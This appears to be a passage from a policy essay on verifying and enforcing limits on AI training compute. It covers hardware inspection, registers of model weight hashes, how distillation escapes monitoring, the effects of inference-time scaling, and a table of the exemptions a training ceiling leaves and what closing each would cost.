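In pre-training, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange corrections to the weights, so they need very fast connections. Chips that serve customers can work in small separate groups, and their load rises and falls with the time of day. Inspectors could look for these differences in network traffic and power use, or limit how fast groups of chips may communicate with one another.

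Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because part of it is inference. Generating attempts accounts for about a fifth of the operations, but it takes up a larger share of the chips' time because inference uses chips inefficiently. If generating attempts achieves 5 percent of the chips' rated speed and the rest of the run achieves 25 percent, the relative times are

2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 for generating attempts
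8 ÷ 0.25 = 32 for everything else

On these assumptions, chips would spend 56 percent of their time on work that looks like serving customers.

Inspectors could check a model's weights instead of interpreting its computation. A company would register a hash of each model it was allowed to run, and equipment in the data centre would confirm at random times that the weights in use matched the register. Chips that serve customers might keep the same weights for weeks, whereas chips in a reinforcement learning run need new weights every time training updates the model. Inspectors could therefore tell the two uses apart without anyone reading customers' messages.

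Allowing fine-tuning would complicate the register. A cloud company might host thousands of versions of a model that its customers had adapted, and each new version would need its own entry. A developer could also try to disguise a large reinforcement learning run as a series of small, legal adaptations. To detect this, inspectors would have to know which version each new one was adapted from and how much compute had gone into the whole series. They would need much the same information to enforce a cumulative ceiling on fine-tuning.

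They could also check that the chips had done the work listed in the company's records. A trusted machine could repeat a random sample of requests with the registered model and compare the answers. To protect customers' privacy, the machine could report only whether the answers matched. The check would take some computing capacity. It would also have to tolerate a few mismatches, because small differences between chips can change a model's answer.

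None of these checks would detect distillation. A teacher model uses the same unchanged weights to generate examples for a student model as it does to serve customers, and the student can be trained later on a few chips somewhere else. To detect distillation by monitoring the teacher, inspectors would have to know who was requesting the text and why.

Checking that a data centre runs only permitted models can therefore leave everyday use alone, at some expense to the owners. Controlling what people do with those models would interfere with everyday use, which is one reason Scher and colleagues propose stopping training before dangerous models exist.

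### How inference-time scaling affects both sides

As companies rely more on inference-time scaling, more of AI's value comes from inference, so a limit on training affects a smaller part of the AI economy. This strengthens the fourth premise. For example, if inference grew from 50 to 80 percent of a company's compute, the share a training limit could affect would fall from 50 to 20 percent.

The same change gives governments more reason to regulate inference, because more of a model's capability then depends on compute that the limit exempts. Regulating inference would also cost more, since the rules would cover 80 percent of the company's compute instead of 50. Inference-time scaling therefore lowers the economic cost of a narrow training limit but also makes the limit less protective.

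Inference took a growing share of OpenAI's compute in 2025, but R&D's share of Anthropic's compute appears to have risen from about 60 percent that year to about two thirds or more in the first half of 2026. Some of that R&D is inference, because models do a growing part of the research. Anthropic warned investors in November that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo. A narrow training limit would exempt the use of models for AI research, which may be their most dangerous use.

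Governments could restrict it without affecting customers, but restricting customers' inference is much harder. In Anthropic's accounts, someone spending $100,000 on an attack like the one on HAWK would look like any of the 11,900 or more customers who spend that much in a year. The company could check the identity of that many customers, and banks routinely check far more. But an identity check doesn't reveal what a customer is trying to do, and falling prices would soon bring the cost of the same amount of inference below any fixed spending limit.

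### What closing each exemption would take

Governments could close some exemptions while affecting very few people. A prohibition without a revenue test would affect only laboratories that can afford to train the largest models. Rules for unreleased models, and for AI companies' use of models in their own research, would also apply to only a handful of companies. These changes would also improve safety the most, because they cover the developers closest to building a dangerous model.

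A cumulative ceiling would spare fine-tuning by nearly every business, but it would restrict the companies and public projects that do extensive further training.

Regulating customers' inference, distillation and small clusters would affect much of everyday use, and people with downloaded models could evade many of the rules. If a government decided that exempting these activities was too dangerous, lowering the ceiling on training would add more safety per person affected than regulating them would, provided the government acted before a dangerous model existed.

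| Exemption | What closing it would require | Who would newly be covered | What safety it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs just below a high ceiling | Lowering the ceiling, for example from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Universities, public institutes and start-ups that train their own models | A margin for better methods and heavy inference |
| Small firms | Dropping the revenue test | A few well-funded laboratories with low sales | A great deal, since a single exempt run could cause a catastrophe |
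| Existing public models | Withdrawing them or restricting access | Nearly everyone who uses AI | Some for models on company servers, little for open-weight ones |
| Existing unreleased models | Evaluating them, locking them away or deleting them | A handful of companies | A great deal, if these are the most dangerous models |
| Fine-tuning | A fixed ceiling on all further training of a model | Companies like Cursor and public projects like Apertus | A block on large gains, but not on cheap removal of safeguards |
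| AI companies' use of models for AI research | Inspectors with access to internal instructions and records | Researchers at frontier companies | Slower progress in training methods, except by outsiders with open-weight models |
| Customers' inference | Spending limits, identity checks and some knowledge of each customer's purpose | Thousands of heavy users at first, and more as prices fall | Protection against expensive attacks, except by people who run downloaded models |
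| Distillation | Records of where training text came from, and a rule that counts the teacher's compute | Anyone who trains a model on much AI-written text | Slower spread of dangerous skills, but no lower peak unless repeated distillation works |
| Clusters of up to 16 H100 chips | Monitoring office servers and eventually home computers | Small firms and households | A chance of detecting small student models and runs split into instalments |
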